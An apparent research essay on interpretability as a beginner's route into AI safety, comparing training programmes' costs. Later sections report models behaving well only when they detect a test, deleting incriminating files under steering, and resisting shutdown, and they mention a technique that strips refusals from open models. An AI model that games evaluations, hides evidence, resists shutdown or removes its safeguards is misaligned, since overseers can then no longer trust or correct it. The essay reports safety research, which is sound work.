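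Participants rate their skill in each subject out of 10 at the start and end of the programme. They also estimate how many weeks they would have needed to reach the same level alone. The table covers ARENA 5.0 (28 people, ended May 2025), ARENA 7.0 (29 people, began January 2026) and ARENA 8.0 (26 people, ended June 2026).

| | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
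| Self-rating, ARENA 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
| Self-rating, ARENA 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| Self-rating, ARENA 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Weeks to learn alone, ARENA 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Weeks to learn alone, ARENA 7.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Weeks to learn alone, ARENA 8.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Evaluations had the largest gain and the shortest self-study time in every cohort. Interpretability had a smaller gain than reinforcement learning in two of the three cohorts, and participants in two of the three cohorts thought it would take the longest to learn alone. After the January 2026 cohort, ARENA's organisers called the interpretability week "arguably the most technically demanding section of our curriculum". In June, several participants found its pace more intense than the rest of the course, and some said they had got only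 about halfway through the material.

On these numbers, interpretability takes more teaching than at least one of the other two projects. A teacher who wants students to feel competent as soon as possible should probably teach evaluations.

### How far to trust the ratings

These ratings measure how competent participants felt, since nobody tested them at the end. Someone who gives themselves 7 for evaluations and 6 for interpretability may have learned equal amounts of both but be more aware of what they still don't know about interpretability. ARENA asked participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. The January group split about evenly between too high, too low and about right, while most of the June group thought theirs had been about right.

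The ranking also depends on the question asked. When ARENA asked about specific tasks, confidence in finding a circuit rose from 4.2 to 8.7 in January, while confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 6.4 to 9.3. Interpretability also had the larger gain in June, but not in the 2025 cohort. People who start at 6.4 have less room to improve, so I wouldn't read much into either comparison alone.

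The order of the weeks could matter too. Interpretability came first in all three cohorts, so participants filled in the final survey three weeks after finishing it but only one week after finishing evaluations, and they may have forgotten some of the interpretability material. They had also become better programmers by the time they reached evaluations. ARENA has swapped reinforcement learning and evaluations and noticed little difference in how engaged people were, but that isn't evidence about the effect of moving interpretability.

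ARENA's participants aren't typical beginners. The programme received 571 applications for the June cohort. Of the 26 people who finished, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already worked on AI safety. The organisers say ARENA isn't a true entry-level programme. A physicist who is used to working with vectors may find interpretability easier than most newcomers would. If so, the table understates the gap between interpretability and evaluations.

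Participants enjoyed interpretability more than evaluations. It was the favourite part of the course for 15 of 29 people in January and 9 of 26 in June, while evaluations were the favourite of four people in January and one in June. Participants in June also complained that the evaluation exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. So the quick results that Nanda values may make interpretability more pleasant to learn, but not quicker. That still helps a teacher, since people who enjoy the exercises are more likely to finish them.

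### What the teaching requires

For the June cohort, ARENA had a programme lead, an operations lead, a head teaching assistant and three more assistants who took turns. One of those three also looked after the computing. ARENA hosted at least two guest speakers a week and provided desks, meals and housing. Participants could call an assistant through Slack, and several said the teaching was one of the best things about ARENA. But some wanted more help, and the organisers are considering bookable one-to-one sessions for the hardest days of the interpretability and reinforcement learning weeks.

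The tutorials are free online, so much of the teaching provides company and structure. One ARENA participant said the program hadn't taught them the material much faster than self-study would have, but had given them the structure and motivation to finish it.

TARA, a part-time programme in Sydney and Melbourne, shows how few resources a structured course can need. It taught ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, with one remote teaching assistant. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 of them finished, meaning they attended at least 10 sessions and completed a project. Participants paid a deposit of A$150, and those who finished got A$165 back.

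The programme cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant and A$994 per person who finished. Each extra student would have cost about A$382 until the group needed a second assistant. These figures are low partly because volunteers organised the programme and two organisations lent it rooms. The organisers expect later rounds to cost more because they would have to pay for work that volunteers did.

The 19 students who finished estimated, on average, a 42% chance that they would have completed the curriculum alone, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course. But if they are roughly right, free tutorials are not enough for most people, and meeting with other students on Saturdays helps a lot.

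TARA spent five Saturdays on transformers and interpretability and three on evaluations, covering about one day of ARENA's material each week. Each session lasted seven and a half hours, and participants studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours between sessions, so interpretability took about 55 hours and evaluations about 33. The organisers left out reinforcement learning for lack of time, though several participants asked for it. Participants were least confident about the last interpretability week, on a small model trained to play the board game Othello.

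### Whether the format can grow

Some people doubt that this kind of teaching can keep up with demand. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who has also taught at ARENA, notes that ARENA trains about 75 people a year while MATS takes more than 200. The author attributes the smaller number to ARENA's reliance on teaching assistants and suggests making its tutorials an entry requirement. Participants would then spend four weeks on one-week research projects, mentored by current fellows from programmes like MATS.

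An ARENA organiser replied that assistants weren't the main bottleneck, and that beginners doing open-ended research would probably need more help. The organiser also doubted that enough applicants would get through the tutorials alone, which fits TARA's 42%. Another commenter expected students to lose hours to software problems whenever the subject changed. The author has since added a note saying scalability isn't an important advantage of the plan.

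I think the organiser is right about this. An exercise with a known answer is easier to supervise than a project, because an assistant who has seen 20 people make the same mistake can spot it at once.

ARBOx, a compressed version of ARENA run in Oxford, saves time by cutting material. One round dropped evaluations and lasted two weeks, with one day on image networks, one on transformers, three on interpretability, two on reinforcement learning and three on a project. Of the 19 participants who answered its survey, 14 were happy with the length and five wanted more time.

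Nanda spends an hour and a half a week supervising each of four pairs of research fellows, which adds up to 72 hours over 12 weeks, or nine hours per fellow. He sees his main job as lending fellows his research taste, which took him years to acquire but takes very little time to use. For example, he can tell a pair in a minute that their experiment won't settle the question. Weekly meetings are enough because his fellows can already run experiments, whereas a beginner whose hook is in the wrong layer needs help that afternoon.

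### What other first projects cost

First projects outside interpretability also require hardware, setup, finding a question, waiting for results and the teacher's time. Prices make some of the comparisons with interpretability fairly clear.

**Evaluations** can be even cheaper than interpretability. The student sends questions to a hosted model, so there is no model to load and no hook to misplace. Suppose the student wants to know whether a warning in the prompt reduces how often a model gives a dishonest answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of $p_1$ to a rate of $p_2$, at the usual 5% threshold, each version of the prompt needs about

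$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

different questions. For a drop from 60% to 50%, that is 385 per version, or 770 in total. If each prompt is 300 tokens long, a small hosted model at $0.135 per million tokens reads all of them for about three cents. The answers cost a little more.

Testing an agent, meaning a model that takes many actions in a row, is much more expensive, because the model rereads everything so far before each action. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a single attempt involves reading

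$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 1{,}275{,}000$$

tokens, which costs 17 cents on the same small model. The 770 attempts then cost about $130. On a model that charges 20 times as much per token they cost about $2,650, though providers often give a discount for text the model has already read. A beginner can avoid this by testing short answers first.

Compared with interpretability, **fine-tuning and reinforcement learning** mainly add waiting time. Training every parameter of a 4-billion-parameter model also takes 64 GB of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter, so a model that runs on a free notebook needs an 80 GB GPU, at $2.09 an hour, to train. A common shortcut called LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead and can fit the job on a 24 GB GPU.

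The rental is affordable either way, but reinforcement learning can take a long time. For example, a run of 500 updates at 20 seconds each takes just under three hours, and the result may be partly luck, so the student should repeat it with different random starting points. Five runs cost about $29 on the larger card and take 14 hours, longer than the MATS task. If the student then finds a mistake in the reward, all five have to start again. ARENA avoids some of this delay by giving participants training settings that already work, because they don't have time to look for their own.

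**Studies with human participants** are the most expensive. The formula that gives 770 prompts also gives 770 people, who would cost $4,620 at $12 an hour for half an hour each, before recruitment fees. Detecting a larger effect, such as a change from 70% to 50%, takes about 180 people and $1,080. University students usually also need ethics approval, which can easily take longer than a weekend project.

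Experts are harder to recruit than members of the public. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had people check 30 pieces of interpretability research by rerunning the code and testing whether the findings held elsewhere. Each check took 2.2 hours on average, for a total of 66 hours. Because their resources were limited, they assigned one person to each piece and used three of the paper's own authors.

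**Theory** needs no hardware and almost no setup. AI models can now check many proofs, so a student doesn't always need a professor to find an algebra mistake. But it is hard to find a question worth proving something about, and then someone who can judge whether the assumptions resemble any real AI system.

The money column below is based on these examples, and the other columns are rough judgements about a student with a tutorial and a coding assistant.

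| First project | Money | Setup | Finding a question | Wait for a result | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on a small model | $0 to $3 | Under an hour | Short, from a list | Seconds to minutes | Moderate |
| Evaluation of short answers | Under $1 | Under an hour | Short, but hard to define well | Minutes | Moderate |
| Evaluation of an agent | $130 to $2,650 | Hours | Moderate | Hours | Moderate |
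| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | $0 to $30 | Hours | Moderate | Hours | Moderate to high |
| Human participants | $1,000 to $4,600 | Weeks, with approval | Moderate | Days | High |
| Theory | $0 | None | Long | Minutes to months | High |

Interpretability therefore takes much less teaching than most of the alternatives, but not less than simple evaluations. Its exercises are better prepared than those for evaluations, though. Participants in June found ARENA's evaluation material less polished and wanted clearer guidance on what separates a good evaluation from a bad one. Someone who repeats the IOI experiment can compare the result with a paper, while someone who writes a new test for dishonesty has to argue that it measures dishonesty at all, which should take some of a teacher's time.

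### Whether AI assistants are removing the advantage

Interpretability was easy to start partly because Nanda, ARENA's founder Callum McDougall and others had already written the difficult code. Coding assistants now write much of this kind of code for any field, so interpretability's head start should matter less.

Nanda wrote in his September 2025 guide that the fellows he had six months earlier were strikingly better than those he had a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. He had no comparison group, and the fellows he selects may have improved for other reasons. In his July interview with Wiblin, he said that language models were very good at lowering the barriers to entry to fields in general and pretty good at junior-level work.

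A beginner in any field can get working code from a coding assistant, but still has to choose the experiment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

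Faster coding could increase interpretability's relative advantage over projects that involve long waits. Suppose an interpretability project takes four hours of coding and one of waiting, and a reinforcement learning project takes eight of each. If a coding assistant cuts the coding time by three quarters, the totals fall from 5 and 16 hours to 2 and 10. The gap shrinks by three hours, but reinforcement learning now takes five times as long instead of about three times. These numbers are invented, but the ratio also rises in other cases where an assistant speeds up the coding and the training run stays as slow as before. Simple evaluations don't involve much waiting either, so faster coding mostly removes any setup advantage interpretability had over them.

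There is little sign so far that assistants have made the curriculum quicker to learn. Participants in the 2025 cohort estimated that all of ARENA's material would take them 9.3 weeks alone, and the estimates in 2026 were 9.4 and 9.6 weeks. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4 in June, but the estimate for reinforcement learning rose. The June participants also rated themselves lower on interpretability at the end than the January participants had, so perhaps they had less to catch up on. These are guesses, and ARENA changes its material between cohorts, but a large saving should have been visible.

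One reason may be that people learn what the code does by writing it. Nanda recommends coding assistants for research but tells beginners working through ARENA to use a chatbot only as a tutor and not to copy its code. A former participant who commented on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* disagreed, saying that coding agents can now handle most of the details in the exercises and that the hard parts of research are asking good questions and designing experiments. If that's right, some of what interpretability courses teach so easily is no longer worth much. Agentic coding was among the topics the June cohort most often asked ARENA to add.

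### AI agents as beginners

Language model agents can now attempt whole beginner projects. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents the circuits from 84 small transformers and asked them to explain each one. The transformers were built so that researchers know what each important component does. The best agent sorted 79% of the components into the correct category out of five, and another correctly described the whole task for 83% of the circuits. Their written descriptions of individual components were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

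The stronger agents usually started with a sensible hypothesis and went wrong when testing it. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because an agent might remember the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes the same problem after comparing agents' explanations with six published circuit analyses.

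*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents on a task closer to a first SAE project. The agents wrote their own test sentences to find which of 131,072 SAE components best represented a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for components chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding components that responded to the concept and not to similar text (92.9 against 98.9). They did much worse when the component had to steer the model's output towards the concept (31.5 for the best agent, against 57.8 for the experts' components).

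The models made mistakes that beginners often make. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English to test a component, and submitted it even though it responded most strongly to the English one. On another task, the same model suspected, as a good student would, that a "cat" component was reacting only to the letters, so it tried the component on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter" and rejected it.

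Nobody gave either set of tasks to human beginners, so it is hard to say whether the agents are better. I suspect they already beat many people in their first week, and newer models have come out since. Agents don't always need a model's internals, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current interpretability tools gave investigating agents no clear advantage over studying behaviour alone.

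Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to ask a student to run a short experiment to find out whether an idea was any good. The researcher can now get that first answer from Claude Code and a few days of GPU time, without taking up another person's time. A quick experiment is still useful to a student as a first project, but a busy supervisor has less need for the result.

The bottleneck in mechanistic interpretability has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them, according to Chenhao Tan (2025). In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, he called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely on a computer and can test causes directly. Bai and colleagues, including Tan, found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the 30 pieces of research they examined, 20 by agents and 10 by people. The failures ranged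 from coding errors that the agent fixed a few steps later to more serious problems, such as a score calculated on a subset of the examples.

A teacher with 30 students would need the same 66 hours to check their write-ups this thoroughly. Bai and colleagues built an agent to do the checking, and it caught 67 of the 87 problems that people had found, plus 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the human evaluators fell from over 80% to about 45% when it had no access to the code or wasn't allowed to run it. A student could run a checker like this before handing in a project, though it may miss some problems that a person would catch.

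## Whether work on small models has helped make the strongest models safer

A weekend project on GPT-2 Small won't by itself make the most capable models safer. It could help indirectly if the techniques also work on much larger models, or if the people who learn them later work on those models. The best-known example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

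Before the release, Anthropic gave the model scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a scan could soon expose the leak, and it can delete the files without leaving a record.

Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned on any of 100 such prompts. But more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test, and it may have behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers investigated this by steering the model away from the idea of a test.

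They made one vector from the prompts "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They took the activations at the last token of each and subtracted:

$$v = x_{\text{fictional}} - x_{\text{real}}$$

They then steered in the opposite direction, subtracting a multiple of $v$ at every token while the model worked through the scenarios. They did the same with vectors from three other pairs of prompts and with ten SAE components, including one that responds to fake or suspicious content. Making a vector like $v$ takes two forward passes, compared with 64 in Nanda's happy and sad exercise, so the method is simple enough for a first project.

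All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it misbehave. In the leak scenario, it did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. The most effective vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, while most of the others produced rates between 0% and 5%. Ten random SAE components, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions, so the increase probably didn't come from just disturbing the model.

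People usually quote the result as a rise from 0% to 8%, but that is the best of 14 vectors on the most responsive of three tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned before steering | Misaligned after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

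Even with steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly, but not entirely, because it noticed when it was being tested.

The steering might also have done more than intended. If a vector contained a bit of "behave ethically" as well as "this is a test", subtracting it would make any model behave worse. Anthropic couldn't rule this out, but considered it unlikely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The researchers also found that, without any steering, four of the SAE components only weakly predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model.

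Newcomers didn't do this work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which discusses the result at length, credits Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic. A beginner could have done the subtraction, but only someone inside the company could have done it on an unreleased Claude model. Choosing the vectors, adding the random controls and interpreting the 8% also took more experience than making the vectors.

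In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods, saying that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed essentially nothing here, while subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts worked. This slightly understates what SAEs contributed. Anthropic's researchers had used one to compare early and late versions of the model, and found that components for fake and fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most on misalignment tests. In a separate set of automated audits, they identified two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from the fictional and real prompts, and the other was an SAE component. The simple vector did about as well as the SAE for far less work, which is still a good reason to try it first.

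### The same method on later models

Tim Hua, a fellow at MATS, was working on the same problem at the time. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, he describes training model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. His models behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use, and steering made them show their ordinary behaviour on prompts that would normally have triggered their test behaviour. Because his team had trained the flaw in, they knew what the models would do outside a test, which Anthropic could only guess at for Sonnet 4.5.

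Anthropic used prompts from Hua's paper, among others, to make steering vectors when it tested its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. A fellow's project rarely contributes so directly to a safety test of a frontier model. Hua had passed a competitive selection process and worked on the project for much longer than a weekend, so this example is better evidence of what MATS fellows can contribute than of what a typical first project can.

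This time, steering made Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but barely changed how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled its misalignment tests, and Hua guesses that the new model therefore relied less on recognizing a test to behave well. He also points out that Anthropic steered at only one layer and didn't eliminate the mentions. Some awareness could have remained, and the experiment would then have missed its effect on behavior.

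Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes a passage reporting that suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect elsewhere. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Steering has become a regular part of these assessments. It gives Anthropic a less favourable estimate of how a model will behave, without improving the behaviour itself.

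Anthropic also tried to use steering on a released model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would sometimes use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the model less helpful for developing frontier AI, without telling the user. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company dropped the plan within 48 hours after a massive negative reaction. It now visibly switches users seeking such help to a weaker model instead. This change made the safeguard visible, so the episode provides little evidence about how well steering would have worked.

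### Probes in deployed systems

Linear probes are the strongest case for a link between beginners' exercises and working safeguards. Anthropic and Google now use these probes to detect misuse of their models.

Anthropic's system looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A separate language model can check every conversation for these attempts, but that takes a lot of computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first check each conversation with a linear probe. The probe uses activations that Claude has already computed, so it adds almost no computation, and it passes only suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language model.

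The full system used less than one-fortieth of the computing needed by a version in which a language model checked everything. Screening with a smaller language model and making the software more efficient cut computing by a factor of 5.4, and adding probes cut it by a further factor of 8. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, while Anthropic's earlier system had refused 0.38%. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the new system, and none found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

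Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential misuse of Claude in real time, as part of its response to the hacking risks of a new model. The company acknowledged that this would sometimes hinder legitimate security researchers.

Google's case shows what a beginner's version leaves out. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, which works on short prompts. But suppose ten tokens in a harmful request score 8 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a 50-token prompt, the average is

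$$\frac{10 \times 8 - 40}{50} = 0.8$$

and the probe flags it. If the same request is hidden in 5,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.98 and the probe misses it.

Training on long prompts would have helped but cost over ten times as much, so the researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Their preferred design takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so scores from the surrounding code can't outweigh those from the request. It performed about as well as having Gemini 2.5 Flash read each prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain gave fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

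However, the probes have a serious weakness against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through, and Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements did little to fix it. A student who trains and tests a probe on short, cooperative prompts won't discover this weakness or the problem with long inputs.

Some of the people who worked on Gemini's probes had learned on small models. Arthur Conmy, who shared first authorship with Kramár, is a former fellow of Nanda's and a co-author of the GPT-2 Small study that students now repeat as an exercise. Bilal Chughtai, another author, had helped to show how much that study's faithfulness score depends on the method. Starting on small models clearly didn't prevent them from doing useful work on a large one, but their careers don't prove that the early projects led to that work, because they might have ended up at Google anyway.

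Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, well before interpretability became a popular way into AI safety, so beginners don't deserve credit for the probe itself. Companies looking for a classifier that needs little compute might have tried probes anyway.

### Predicting large models from small ones

The Gemini researchers could test their probes on Gemini, but people without access to a frontier model need to know whether results on small models hold for larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied this systematically in 20 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

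They trained probes on six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones and spotting harmful requests. They built their own datasets because many public ones were so easy that a probe did nearly perfectly after seeing 32 examples. In their harder data, examples come in almost identical pairs. A harmful request might mention printing "twenty pound notes", and the harmless version "stage money notes".

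To measure a probe's error $E$, they took the chance that it gives a random harmless example a higher score than a random harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With plenty of labelled examples, the error fell steadily as models grew:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, $A$ was 0.15 and $\alpha$ was 0.22, so doubling the size of the model cut the error by about 14%. With a limited number of labels $D$, the error was roughly

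$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ was 3,400. A student with 1,000 labels and a 3-billion-parameter model should therefore expect an error of about 0.37, which isn't much better than guessing. The same 1,000 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model should give about 0.18. A simpler probe that reads only the last token gets close to its best performance with fewer labels, so it suits a small project better.

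Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This is good evidence that experiments on small models can help plan experiments on larger ones. But the best probes on the largest model had an error of only 0.056, so a prediction that misses by 0.02 there is off by more than a third.

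The constants also differ between families. Doubling the size of a model cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3, so a student can't fit the formula to small Qwen models and use it to predict the error for Claude. Anthropic could fit it to its own smaller models, though nobody has yet published a test on a frontier model. The formulas cover only probes, so they don't predict whether a circuit in GPT-2 Small has a counterpart in a model thousands of times larger.

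### What fellows' projects have led to

Several projects by Nanda's fellows used methods a beginner would recognise. In the most famous, Andy Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024. Their result is useful evidence of how weak safety training can be. But anyone with an open-weight model can use the same technique to remove its refusals, so the most direct application makes models less safe.

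When developers train a model further on new data, every example may contain an unwanted clue, such as a sign that the model is in a training environment. The developers then have no examples without the clue that could teach the model to ignore it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang addressed this problem by removing, during training, the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

The two fellows used this method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Other fellows reproduced emergent misalignment in very small models, so researchers can study it on cheap hardware. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the concept-removal project as an example of well-directed research, but doesn't mention any company using the method to train a released model. The project also shows how long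 such work can take, since the two fellows went through several failed methods and datasets before finding one that worked.

Another pair, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they stumbled on components that were active when a model recognised the name of a person or thing. Steering with those components could make the model invent facts about something it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Nanda's team thinks the finding mattered more as evidence that researchers can use SAEs to find things they weren't looking for than for what it showed about made-up answers.

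At Anthropic, Christina Lu led a MATS project under Lindsey that began with the question of what a chat model's "assistant" character is. The group explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent that character, and then planned to test whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. This work could not have been done in a weekend, even though finding a direction and steering with it are among the first things students learn.

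### The models researchers chose to study

These successes are a selection from a field that mostly studied much weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. They compared the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models were available. Only a few studied models that scored 70% or more.

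Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the cost and difficulty of running large models were partly to blame. They had a reason to emphasise this problem, since they had built a service to solve it, but their explanation fits with how much easier GPT-2 Small is to use.

The survey shows which models researchers used, but not that their findings were wrong or failed to carry over. It is also getting old, because its papers came from a review published in 2024. Many current models with about 4 billion parameters score well above 40% and run on a free GPU, so a student can now avoid the weakest models without spending anything. The best models have improved too, however.

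### Two cases where simpler methods won

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and later decided that it had been measuring the wrong thing. An SAE's rewritten version of a model's activations is never quite the same as the original. The team tried to make the two as similar as possible without using more components. One common measure looks at how much worse the model predicts text when it has to use the rewritten activations:

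$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error with its activations set to zero, replaced by the SAE's version, or left alone. If these errors are 7, 3.2 and 3, the SAE recovers 95%. It's hard to say what anyone can do with 95% that they couldn't do with 90%, or whether the missing 5% contains what a safety team is looking for.

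The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE components would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from models. Nanda said in his December 2025 talk that SAEs are good for coming up with ideas about an unfamiliar model, but that steering vectors and linear probes do better when researchers already know which concept they want.

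The team gave SAE research a lower priority but didn't abandon it, and Google DeepMind announced its second collection of free SAEs about three weeks after publishing this reassessment. The episode is mildly encouraging for beginners, because SAEs, which they can't afford to train, did worse than techniques they can build in an afternoon.

In the other case, the team didn't need a model's internals. Researchers had seen models resist shutdown in an experiment where the model solves maths problems on a computer. The model learns that the computer will shut down when it requests the next problem, and finds a script it can disable to prevent the shutdown. Some models disabled the script even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team wanted to know whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to preserve itself.

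The researchers started by reading the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. Gemini had instructions to finish the problems and wrote that it couldn't do so if the machine shut down. Sometimes it wrote that the script might be the real puzzle. The researchers then changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and Gemini complied every time. It also complied when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model. Nanda told Wiblin that this was "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

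The explanation doesn't cover every model, because another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Reading a model's reasoning may not always work this well. Nanda called the ability "very fragile" in his interview with Wiblin. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

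The shutdown case suggests that researchers can understand a model without using hooks. Newcomers could also do this kind of work, because the experiment needed even less equipment than patching does. Nanda pointed out that anyone could have done it with an open-weight reasoning model. The team contributed by thinking of another explanation and testing it, a habit students can also practise on GPT-2 Small.

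### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

These experiences led to the change of direction that Nanda's team announced in December 2025. The team now works towards specific safety goals and checks its progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is one that researchers can measure on today's models, since they can't yet study the future models they are worried about.

If the goal is to prevent future models from behaving differently in tests, a suitable proxy task is to find a current model that does this and try to stop it. The team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the goal. They should try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or adding a steering vector, and invent something new only if those fail.

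Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to work it out. A student can do something similar by using an explanation to predict which small edit to a prompt will change the model's behaviour.

The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but recommends reviewing the work after about two weeks and looking for a proxy task that would confirm their findings. It also wants them to start in a "robustly useful setting", where discoveries are likely to matter for several reasons. Its examples include models that reason at length and real cases of models deceiving people.

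The team leaves toy models and GPT-2 Small off the list because it thinks they are so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't appear anywhere else. It leaves out specially trained model organisms for the same reason, despite praising several projects that used them. It accepts that projects in all these settings can be great, but expects a more convincing argument for how each project helps with safety.

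This judgement is about research and doesn't rule out using GPT-2 Small for teaching. Work on GPT-2 Small has also influenced the team's view of the field. The team cites self-repair as one reason to doubt that models can be completely reverse-engineered, and students encounter self-repair in GPT-2 Small as backup heads.

### Objections to proxy tasks

The most obvious danger is that researchers get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test of such cases and still miss a model that lies more carefully.

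Nanda's team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could diverge from the goal it stands for, and to change the task when it does. Critics think this understates the problem, because nobody has a reliable way of telling when a proxy has stopped being a good one. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, for example, if researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they could have found one that simply made the model less ethical, and it would have looked like a better way of suppressing awareness of tests. Lindsey's team therefore avoids optimising for the amount of misbehaviour. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way.

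Another complaint is that proxy tasks favour control over understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more work than editing prompts, but both get the same score if they change the model's behaviour equally. A project that teaches people something new about how models work could therefore score lower than one that only finds a better prompt. The team answers that predicting a model's behaviour can itself be the proxy task. That helps with discoveries that lead to quick predictions, but not with those that take years to become useful.

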